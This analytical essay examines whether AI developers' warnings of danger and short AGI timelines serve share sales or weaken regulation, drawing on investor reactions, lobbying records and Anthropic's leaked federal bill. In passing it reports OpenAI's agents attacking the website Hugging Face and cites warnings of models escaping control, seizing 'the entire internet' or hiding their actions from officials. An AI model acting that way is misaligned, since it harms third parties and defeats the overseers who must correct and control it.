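Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 American housing collapse, gave the most cynical account. On 13 September he asked people to understand "how self-serving it is" for OpenAI, Anthropic and other big companies to call for a slowdown (quoted in Scott, 2026, *Michael Burry Makes Bold Claim About OpenAI And Anthropic*). Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es ‘pura exageración y palabrería’* (2026), a Mexican report, gives more of his reasoning. Burry argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will never become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down. He also argued that a slowdown would protect established companies from rivals who are catching up. He thinks the talk of danger is only hype, which companies need when they are about to sell shares. Finally, he thought a voluntary slowdown would hide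 a real slowdown in the companies' growth while they postponed their share sales.

Burry's last claim can be checked against Anthropic's sales. By outside estimates, its annualised revenue grew by more than $15 billion in June and July, to over $65 billion. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports later figures from the company's filings, which imply $71 billion at the end of September and give $81 billion a month later. Annualised revenue grew by at most about $3 billion a month in August and September, much less than in June and July, and then by $10 billion in October. If the earlier estimates are right, Burry had noticed a real slowdown when he wrote, but it didn't last. Anthropic also didn't postpone its share sale.

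Burry also has a financial stake in the argument. By September he had bought put options, which gain value when prices fall, and he later wrote that markets "should tank hard" to prevent both companies from listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic's IPO Filing Changes Nothing*. By his own standard, his posts are self-serving too, but a financial motive doesn't make his claims or the companies' claims wrong. In October he added that the technology is improving and that this has nothing to do with his bet, which is based on debt, chip demand and the companies' finances.

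Seymour, unlike Burry, thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but mistaken. He accepts that researchers use "goal" as shorthand for a model reliably behaving in a certain way. He objects when they treat that goal as a real cause that could make the model want to survive, gather resources and deceive people. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does.

This objection may be less decisive than he hopes. A chess program has no desires, yet it protects its king, because programs that lose their king lose the game. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models will develop similar habits and keep them in situations that nobody trained them for. Seymour is more useful here when he explains why people who worry about AI build it anyway. They argue that if conscientious developers stay out, worse ones will build it. A warning can therefore justify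 a company's existence to its own staff, a use that has little to do with investors.

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, allows that the danger may be real. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. He jokes that if AI can end civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He points out that Musk and others used language very like Coxon's when they called for a pause in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

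That sequence doesn't show that the warnings brought the money in, because ChatGPT had come out a few months before the 2023 letter and its success would have attracted investors anyway. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI also counts against the idea that warnings work as advertising. He found themes of efficiency and of empowering entrepreneurs, and the commercials he describes offer help with book clubs and fan letters. If danger sold chatbots to the public, one might expect companies to use it in their commercials, though advertisements aimed at investors could well be different.

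So two of the three critics make claims about the warnings' effect, and only Burry makes one about intent. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reports, in Chinese, a discussion in which TechCrunch editors also disagreed. Kirsten Korosec suggested that the companies may be showing off unintentionally, since nobody fears losing control of a weak model. Sean O'Kane thought recent incidents, such as an attack by OpenAI's agents on the website Hugging Face, looked like signs that the companies hadn't fully mastered their own models, not like publicity.

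### Alexander's three replies

In his October defence of the companies against critics like these, Scott Alexander first replies that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023.

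This is good evidence that the fear isn't a corporate invention. But some of Alexander's examples are less independent than they sound. Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. Paul Christiano, whom Alexander lists among those who left OpenAI, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to The Business Times. The survey is more convincing, since most of its respondents are academics.

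But when people outside a company share its worries, that supports what the company says without explaining why it says it in public. A firm that sells burglar alarms may quote accurate police statistics in its advertisements because frightened householders buy alarms. Similarly, Anthropic could publicise a real danger partly because doing so helps the company.

The survey also supports the warnings of extinction better than the dates attached to them. As Alexander describes it, the question about extinction had no deadline, whereas Hubinger spoke of the next ten years and Coxon of the end of the decade. The same researchers' median estimate of when machines would outperform people at every task was 2042. Someone could agree that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity and still think that Coxon's date is far too early.

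Alexander's second reply is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Besides Amodei's 2013 debate, he quotes a July 2017 podcast, from when Amodei was an employee at OpenAI. Amodei said he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That is close to what he proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier" nine years later. He held the idea four years before Anthropic existed, so the company's share sale can't explain it.

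It could still explain when and how loudly he publishes the idea. Even in 2017, the fear was useful as well as sincere. Jacobin notes that OpenAI's founders had used the danger in 2015 as part of their case for starting the organisation to compete with Google's DeepMind. Such an organisation needs the fear to attract staff and donors from its first day, so we can't tell from a long record of warnings whether they were made out of belief or because they were useful. But the record does count heavily against Burry's suggestion that the warnings are hype for a share sale.

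The third reply is that if these corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". This has some merit, because warnings invite regulation, alarm the public and give critics something to quote. Paul Kedrosky told Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, that some investors fear the talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in the companies, which would dilute the investors' own stakes.

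Whether the plot would be dumb depends on how large those costs are. In an earlier example, an investor valued a company at $630 billion when he gave it a 5 percent chance of building AGI, and at $860 billion when he gave it 10 percent. Suppose a frightening warning raises his estimate from 5 to 10 percent but also makes him fear government intervention. The warning still raises the price unless he expects intervention to cost more than about 27 percent of the company's value, because 860 × (1 − 0.27) is roughly 630. A one in five chance that the government takes half the company would cost only 10 percent. But if the warning barely changes his estimate, even a small risk of intervention makes it a mistake. Nobody has good figures for either effect, so it's hard to say whether the scheme would be foolish or clever.

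Alexander's reply works only if executives would recognise that the scheme was bad. But companies sometimes do foolish things, and at least one analyst told Peck that the scheme might be quite good.

### What investors and customers did

The most direct evidence comes from the analysts and investors whom Peck interviewed two days after Coxon's resignation. Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P answered "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focused on revenue, and added that the attention was "what you want" when a company is promoting a share sale. Peck also describes how danger could increase demand directly, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves if it created serious threats.

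That last argument applies better to warnings about hacking than to warnings about extinction. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic said that its model Mythos could find flaws in a wide range of software, and gave access only to selected companies, which could use it to repair their systems. The threat of hacking creates customers for such a model, but companies have no obvious reason to buy more AI because it might escape everyone's control.

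Investors may ignore extinction for a simpler reason, which is that it would make all their investments equally worthless to them. Suppose someone can put $100 into AI shares that he expects to double, or into a bond that will pay $105. He then learns that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Since he can't spend money if he is dead, the shares are now worth 0.9 × 200 = $180 to him on average, and the bond 0.9 × 105 = $94.50. The shares are still worth about 1.9 times as much as the bond. If the 10 percent were instead the chance of a failure that ruined only the company, the bond would still be worth $105, and the shares would be worth only about 1.7 times as much.

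A warning of extinction therefore deters investors less than a warning of ordinary failure, at least if they have already decided to invest somewhere. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, seems to think this way. He told Peck that he worries much less about AI ending humanity than about a fault like the flawed software update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's value. The Business Times calls buying Anthropic's shares "both perverse and sensible" for much the same reason.

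Anthropic's listing shows that the warnings didn't frighten buyers away. The company priced its shares above its planned range. NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?* reports that the shares closed 17 percent higher on the first day, at $97.17, although the Nasdaq index fell 2.3 percent. But the listing doesn't show whether the warnings helped, because they had been public for more than two months and investors already knew about them when the company set its price.

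Investors had many other reasons to buy. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300 percent, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that funds which track a market index will buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Those funds buy whatever the index contains, regardless of their managers' views on extinction. If the warnings raised the share price by 1 percent, the effect would be impossible to detect in one day's trading, but it would have added about $1.5 billion to the stakes of Amodei and his six co-founders, which the same report values at nearly $150 billion.

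Customers didn't abandon Anthropic either, as the October revenue shows. But new products and prices also affected that revenue, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of the warnings any better than the share price can.

The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* mentions studies going back to the 1940s which found that people can argue more persuasively by admitting the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. An executive who admits that his product is dangerous may therefore gain credibility for everything else he says. But the finding may not apply here, because saying that a product might kill the customer is much more extreme than admitting a weakness in an argument.

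The effect may also wear off. In 2019 OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, then released it, and the predicted harm didn't follow. Jones argues that repeated alarms make people doubt all warnings about AI, including the ones he thinks are justified, such as warnings of attacks on infrastructure. He offers no survey to support this, but it's plausible. If he is right, a company that raises false alarms to attract money will find it harder to be believed when it needs help.

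### Companies that reject the warnings

Developers can raise money without warning of danger. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried about extinction. If money drives them both, LeCun has as much reason to reassure people as Amodei has to alarm them, so critics who treat warnings as sales pitches should be equally suspicious of denials.

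Nvidia is a more informative case. Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown, yet his company was among the buyers of $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Nvidia evidently didn't need to share Amodei's view of the danger to invest. It also sells chips to Anthropic, which gave it a reason to invest regardless of what either man believed.

Anthropic is worth far more than LeCun's company, but it also has enormous sales, so the gap doesn't show that warning of danger raises a company's valuation. At the close of its first day of trading, investors valued Anthropic at about 16 times its annualised revenue, or about 22 times counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. If warnings do raise valuations, a developer with similar sales and growth whose leader dismisses the danger should be worth less per dollar of revenue, but no such company was on the stock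 market when Anthropic listed.

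## Whether short timelines delay or weaken regulation

Lawmakers hear the same forecasts as investors, and critics say the forecasts lead lawmakers to write weak rules or none. Critics give four different explanations for this but often don't distinguish between them.

One argument against regulation is the race with China. If AGI is near, and the country that builds it first gains a lasting advantage, rules that slow American developers could give China that advantage. A short timeline makes this argument stronger. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and a testing rule would delay them by three months. They have plenty of time to make up the delay if AGI is twenty years away, but they may not if it is two years away.

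Forecasts that make lawmakers fear AI will soon end humanity may also distract them from harms it already causes, such as biased loan decisions. Critics also say that frightened lawmakers write rules that favor incumbents, because only large companies can afford to comply. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with about two hours of sales at its October 2026 rate, but a startup with annual sales of $10 million would have to close.

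Finally, officials may postpone rules until someone understands AGI better. The AI Now Institute makes a similar point when it calls AGI an excuse for governments to do nothing about existing systems. But a short timeline is a reason to start sooner. If a law takes three years to write, pass and bring into force, lawmakers in 2026 who expect AGI in 2029 have to start now, while those who expect it in 2045 can wait sixteen years.

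Each explanation predicts different lobbying:

| Explanation | Developers should ask for | Developers should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Race with China | Export controls, cheap power, few duties at home | Any rule that slows training or release |
| Distraction | Rules about extinction and future systems | Rules on bias, privacy and copyright |
| Rules that suit incumbents | Strict licences, soon, for small firms too | Exemptions for small firms |
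| Postponement | Studies, voluntary pledges, freezes on new laws | Deadlines |

Delaying regulation conflicts with using it to protect incumbents, because a licensing law can't keep rivals out until it is in force. A critic who accuses one company of wanting both should say which laws it wants soon and which it wants late. A light federal law that overrides stricter state laws (preemption) could serve both aims, because it would give large developers rules they can accept and block the stricter state ones.

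### What policy experts have seen companies do

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks in America and Europe. None was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

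Experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named advocacy (such as private meetings and dinners) in 13, influence over academics in 10, and information management (usually withholding information) in 9. As an example of agenda-setting, one expert said that companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating AI to win an arms race with China.

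Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said developers weren't trying to keep competitors out because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That reason no longer applies to a company with Anthropic's sales. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, and that reason has become stronger since.

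*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades. This admission is more credible because the paper argues against a central AI regulator, and a history of such lobbying would have helped its case. It predicts more trouble from groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry.

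The experts' answers point towards delayed or weak regulation, and away from the regulatory capture that Sacks accused Anthropic of. But Wei and colleagues spoke to a small sample, recruited partly through people they knew, and the list they showed may have prompted some answers. The number of experts who mention a method also doesn't measure how well it works. Most of the experts didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy. The researchers' definition of capture requires both industry influence and a result that harms the public.

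The interviews also give little sign that dates for AGI are what persuades policymakers. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of AI companies using methods of regulatory capture. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Industries used all three long before anyone forecast AGI. Birhane is a critic of the developers and signed the letter against von der Leyen's speech, so she had good reason to notice if AGI forecasts had been the most common argument.

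Companies also send written comments when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for ideas. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 such requests about AI. When comment length was held constant, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies are overwhelming regulators with technical material.

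Comments may not change rules much anyway. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which Love found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Neither result rules out that forecasts influence officials. A count of citations would miss a chief executive who tells the White House, without citing a source, that powerful AI will arrive in 2027.

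### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction claim with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Except for a control group that read nothing, each participant read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about one of three subjects: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the harm it does now, or its benefits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

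The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the first study, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the third study, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

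One contrary result came from the second study, of 3,000 people, in which those who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and after they corrected for the number of tests, this result fell just short of significance (P = 0.051). In the third study, of 4,800 people, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which is well within chance. Weighted by the number of participants, the two results average to a fall of roughly 0.09 points, which is too small to matter much even if it is real.

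These experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can worry about two things at once. A legislature may be different, since its committees have time for a limited number of hearings and must choose their subjects. The researchers also measured opinions soon after people had read the headlines, and they didn't compare early dates for AGI with late ones. A critic could therefore accept the results and still argue that short timelines distract legislators.

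Talk of extinction might also weaken regulation by failing to rouse the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. It tested messages on 1,063 people and reports that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If this is right, a developer who wanted to avoid regulation would do better to talk about extinction than about unemployment. Amodei talked prominently about both in 2025, which does not fit that strategy.

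State lawmakers, at least, don't seem to have been too distracted by talk of AGI to legislate. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives an industry count of 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Nobody knows how many would have passed if executives had never mentioned AGI. Lawmakers may also have to choose between present and future harms less often than critics suppose. One reader who expects AGI soon replied under *AGI Hype* that most present harms come from mechanisms similar to those that would make AGI dangerous, so rules that address present harms might also help with future ones.

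### What developers asked for, and when

Developers' policy requests are mostly public and dated, so anyone can compare them with the forecasts the same developers made at the time.

| Date | Developer | Forecast around that time | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | AI could exceed experts in most fields within ten years | A federal agency to license powerful models |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Superintelligence perhaps "a few thousand days" away | Reject California's bill SB 1047 |
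| August 2024 | Anthropic | Powerful AI as early as 2026 | Favourable to SB 1047 after changes |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Government testing, export controls, security standards, 50 gigawatts of power |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | AGI probably by January 2029 | Relief from state AI laws |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | The same | A light federal framework, with no approval before release |
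| September 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Pass California's bill SB 53 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 (a target) | Mandatory national safety rules |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | AI systems could seize "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months (a warning) | Its own federal bill |

In March 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the same White House request for information. Their leaders' forecasts were about two years apart, and both were very early by most experts' standards, but the companies asked for different things. Covarrubias (2025), in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, summarises Anthropic's ten pages as a call for more government capacity to test models, tighter export controls, security standards for laboratories and a great deal of electricity. Both companies cited the race with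 China, Anthropic to support restrictions on what China could buy and OpenAI to oppose restrictions at home. OpenAI wanted the federal government to exempt companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal officials, warning that burdensome state laws would benefit China.

OpenAI's submission is the clearest example of the race argument in the developers' own record. Anthropic's submission doesn't fit any of the four explanations well. Anthropic asked the government to do more, though its proposals gave most of the new work to officials and few new duties to Anthropic. After the White House published its plan that July, Anthropic said export controls and transparency standards for AI development were still needed.

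Altman's record also partly fits the race argument, since he asked for lighter regulation as his forecast got shorter. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take the licence away. Two years later, when he expected AGI sooner, he told the Senate commerce committee that it would be disastrous if developers needed government approval before releasing a model. But by then there was a new president who wanted less regulation, and a company that hoped for the government's help had good reason to ask for what it was likely to get.

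In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national safety rules. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and some sort of regulation looked more likely by then. OpenAI's forecast timelines had not lengthened, so Altman's requests seem to follow political conditions more closely than they follow his timeline.

The California bills divided the companies in a similar way. SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophes and let the state sue them if they didn't. OpenAI opposed it, saying that such rules should be federal. Anthropic first asked for changes that would have limited the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm occurred, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which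 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed that bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as complying if they had already made similar federal or European commitments.

Amodei has also used his short timeline to argue against delaying regulation. In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, he wrote in the New York Times that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so ten years was far too long. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. His essay probably had little to do with such a lopsided vote, but he was using the forecast to argue for the opposite of what the critics would predict.

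On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that promises internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The postponement explanation predicts this kind of pledge, since it lets officials say they have acted. Tran and colleagues cite an argument by Yew and Judge that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour the companies. But Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for binding law that autumn, while Nvidia's Huang and Meta's Zuckerberg, who signed the same text, opposed a coordinated slowdown. The signatures are therefore little evidence of how a company's timeline affects what it wants.

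### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic's draft federal law is the best evidence of what a developer with a short timeline wants, because the company chose the wording. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

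Developers would also have to test their models and let outside evaluators check them. In exchange, the bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. This fits poorly with the distraction explanation, because those laws deal with present harms, and a developer trying to distract from present harms would want those laws overridden too.

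Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the framework behind the draft bill covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research is above $1 billion. A small rival would have no new costs and might even gain, since its larger competitors would have to pay for audits. The draft therefore fits poorly with the common claim that incumbents support regulation to burden smaller rivals.

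The critics complained that the bill was too gentle on Anthropic. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker. He pointed out that evaluators wouldn't need a licence under the draft, so they could compete to offer developers the easiest checks at the lowest price. Mowshowitz concluded in his thezvi post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

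Bullock explained the weak shutdown power more sympathetically, saying that a president could abuse a strong one to punish a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. That worry explains the court's role in the bill, but it explains the override of state laws less well because no president controls those laws.

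The draft is also hard to reconcile with some of Anthropic's own statements. In June the company said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", so the draft is consistent with that position only if the company's bill counts as strong. In September, Amodei warned that AI systems might seize "the entire internet" within six to twelve months if development went unchecked. Someone who feared that would presumably want officials to be able to act fast in an emergency. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, but officials would first have to prove that the danger was imminent, and if a model hid what it was doing, they might not find out in time.

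After several days of criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The episode is fair evidence that a company can forecast danger within a year and still ask for weaker rules than others who share its fears. It doesn't show that the forecast made the rules weaker, because Anthropic would have had the same commercial and political reasons to want a lenient bill if it had expected AGI in 2045.

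### Do people with shorter timelines want less regulation?

Among the best-known actors, those who forecast AGI soonest are not the ones who resist regulation the most. We would expect them to be if short timelines served mainly to hold off regulation.

| Actor | Expects AGI or something like it | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2026 or 2027 | In favour, though his draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act |
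| Musk | By the end of 2027 | Backed SB 1047; his company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law |
| Hassabis | In two to three years | Wants urgent action on the risks |
| Altman | By January 2029 | In favour in 2023, against approval before release in 2025, in favour in 2026 |
| Ng | Decades away | Opposed SB 1047 |
| LeCun | Not from language models | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Trump administration | Trump calls warnings of doom a hoax | Against new federal rules and many state laws |

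Amodei, Musk and Altman have each supported a binding law at some point. Shrivastava reported in *Speed to safety* (July 2026) that Hassabis had called for urgent action because AGI might be only a few years away, and that Amodei wanted the government to regulate leading models like aircraft, with tests, audits and the power to block a release. Ng and LeCun, who reject short timelines, were among the most prominent opponents of SB 1047.

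In this small group, people with shorter timelines tend to support regulation more, probably because people who expect very powerful AI soon also tend to think it dangerous. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years can reasonably see a law to prevent AI catastrophes as a burden with no benefit. Ng runs a venture fund, and LeCun worked for Meta when he opposed the bill, so self-interest may have shaped their views as much as Amodei's.

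The table includes only famous people, and a different selection could show a different pattern. It also relies mainly on what they say in public, and such statements are easy to make. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws. He believes that AGI is very near and has spent his own money opposing regulation, so he fits the critics' charge better than anyone in the table.

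Musk's record supports the distraction explanation in particular. He backed SB 1047, which dealt with future catastrophes, but xAI sued over Colorado's law, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems that companies already use. This is consistent with a developer preferring rules about the future to rules about the present. However, the evidence covers only two laws, and xAI may have sued mainly because of what Colorado's law would have cost it.

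### Who has held rules back

In the United States, the strongest pressure against AI laws has come from officials and trade groups who don't argue that AGI is near. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill requiring safety plans from large developers was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote and then died in the Senate. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement for the state's AI law in May, before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department against the original law.

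The administration makes the race argument without citing short timelines. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised AI leaders for "alarmism without solutions" and said that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). When an interviewer asked him about executives who call for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

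The industry's main trade argument doesn't depend on AGI either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wants a single national standard because following different rules in each state is expensive. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Of that, $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions.

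Critics can answer that years of talk about AGI made the race with China seem urgent, even to officials who now dismiss such talk. That may be so, but governments ran similar races before anyone used the term AGI. The AI Now Institute itself recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI.

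Opponents of delaying regulation have also used short timelines to make their case. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If Congress had passed it that summer, the freeze would have lasted until the middle of 2029, after the date by which Altman expects AGI. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, made the same point at a debate in Washington on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

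By then Congress was moving away from a freeze. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, an arrangement called floor preemption. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. In that form, the act would no longer shield developers from stricter state laws.

Europe gives the critics a more promising case, because a leader who had publicly accepted a short timeline later sought to delay rules about present harms. Von der Leyen repeated the executives' short timeline in a speech in May 2025. That November, her Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The postponement became law in July 2026, days before the duties were due to begin. But the Commission said the technical standards weren't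 ready, and more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause because they found the rules too complicated. To show that the forecasts contributed to the delay, critics would need internal documents in which officials gave the nearness of AGI as a reason to wait. The Commission has already disclosed its sources for the speech, so a researcher could request these documents too.

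## Whether failed forecasts are used against regulation or a shutdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people had expected a bigger advance. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". His post is the clearest case of an official declaring an AGI forecast a failure, so it is a good test of the claim that people use failed forecasts to argue against regulation.

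Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post in full. According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He countered that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were starting to specialise. He also said that open-source models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost. People still had to give models their goals and check their output, so he thought predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

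Sacks disputed how AI would develop more than when AGI would arrive. He also admitted that "this could change", and he didn't name any law to drop or block. He came closest to discussing regulation when he warned that governments and companies might together use "Trust & Safety" as a pretext for censorship, but that worry doesn't depend on AGI being late.

His evidence is also weaker evidence about a take-off than he thought. A take-off would begin once AI could do most of the work of AI research, and close competition before that point doesn't show what would happen after it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of the use of AI in research. This speedup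 isn't a take-off, but it suggests that August 2025 was too early to rule one out.

Later that month Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in Transformer's *AI’s child safety failures are becoming unignorable*. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, makes the remark sound slightly stronger than it was by putting the word "disproven" in quotation marks, though the tweet he reproduces doesn't contain it. Krishnan said he would explain his view separately, and Mowshowitz complained that the only reason anyone had heard so far was GPT-5.

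None of the developers' best-known dates for AGI had passed when Krishnan wrote this. A product had disappointed people, which is some evidence about the pace of progress but doesn't show that a forecast had failed.

### What happened to state laws

In December 2025, four months after these remarks, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Disappointment with GPT-5 does not explain the policy of overriding those laws, which predates the model. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that June. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, two weeks before GPT-5 came out. In his speech announcing the plan, Trump called for a federal framework to override state laws, according to Dean Ball, who had just left his job as a White House adviser (Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*).

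Officials gave other reasons for the order. According to the order's text, quoted in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026), American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the country is to dominate AI. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks blamed a "fit of pessimism" and worried that 1,200 state AI laws could make America lose the race, though he was presumably counting bills, most of which never became law. He talked about China and public opinion, and did not argue that the laws were pointless because AGI had failed to arrive.

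GPT-5 may still have made the policy easier to defend. Within days of the launch, Transformer predicted that policymakers would take it as a sign of a slowdown and that preparing for powerful AI would seem less urgent. Ball said that most people in the administration already thought an "intelligence explosion" unlikely, and a disappointing model would have strengthened that view. But to show that GPT-5 changed policy, a critic would need evidence such as a lawmaker dropping a bill and citing GPT-5 as the reason.

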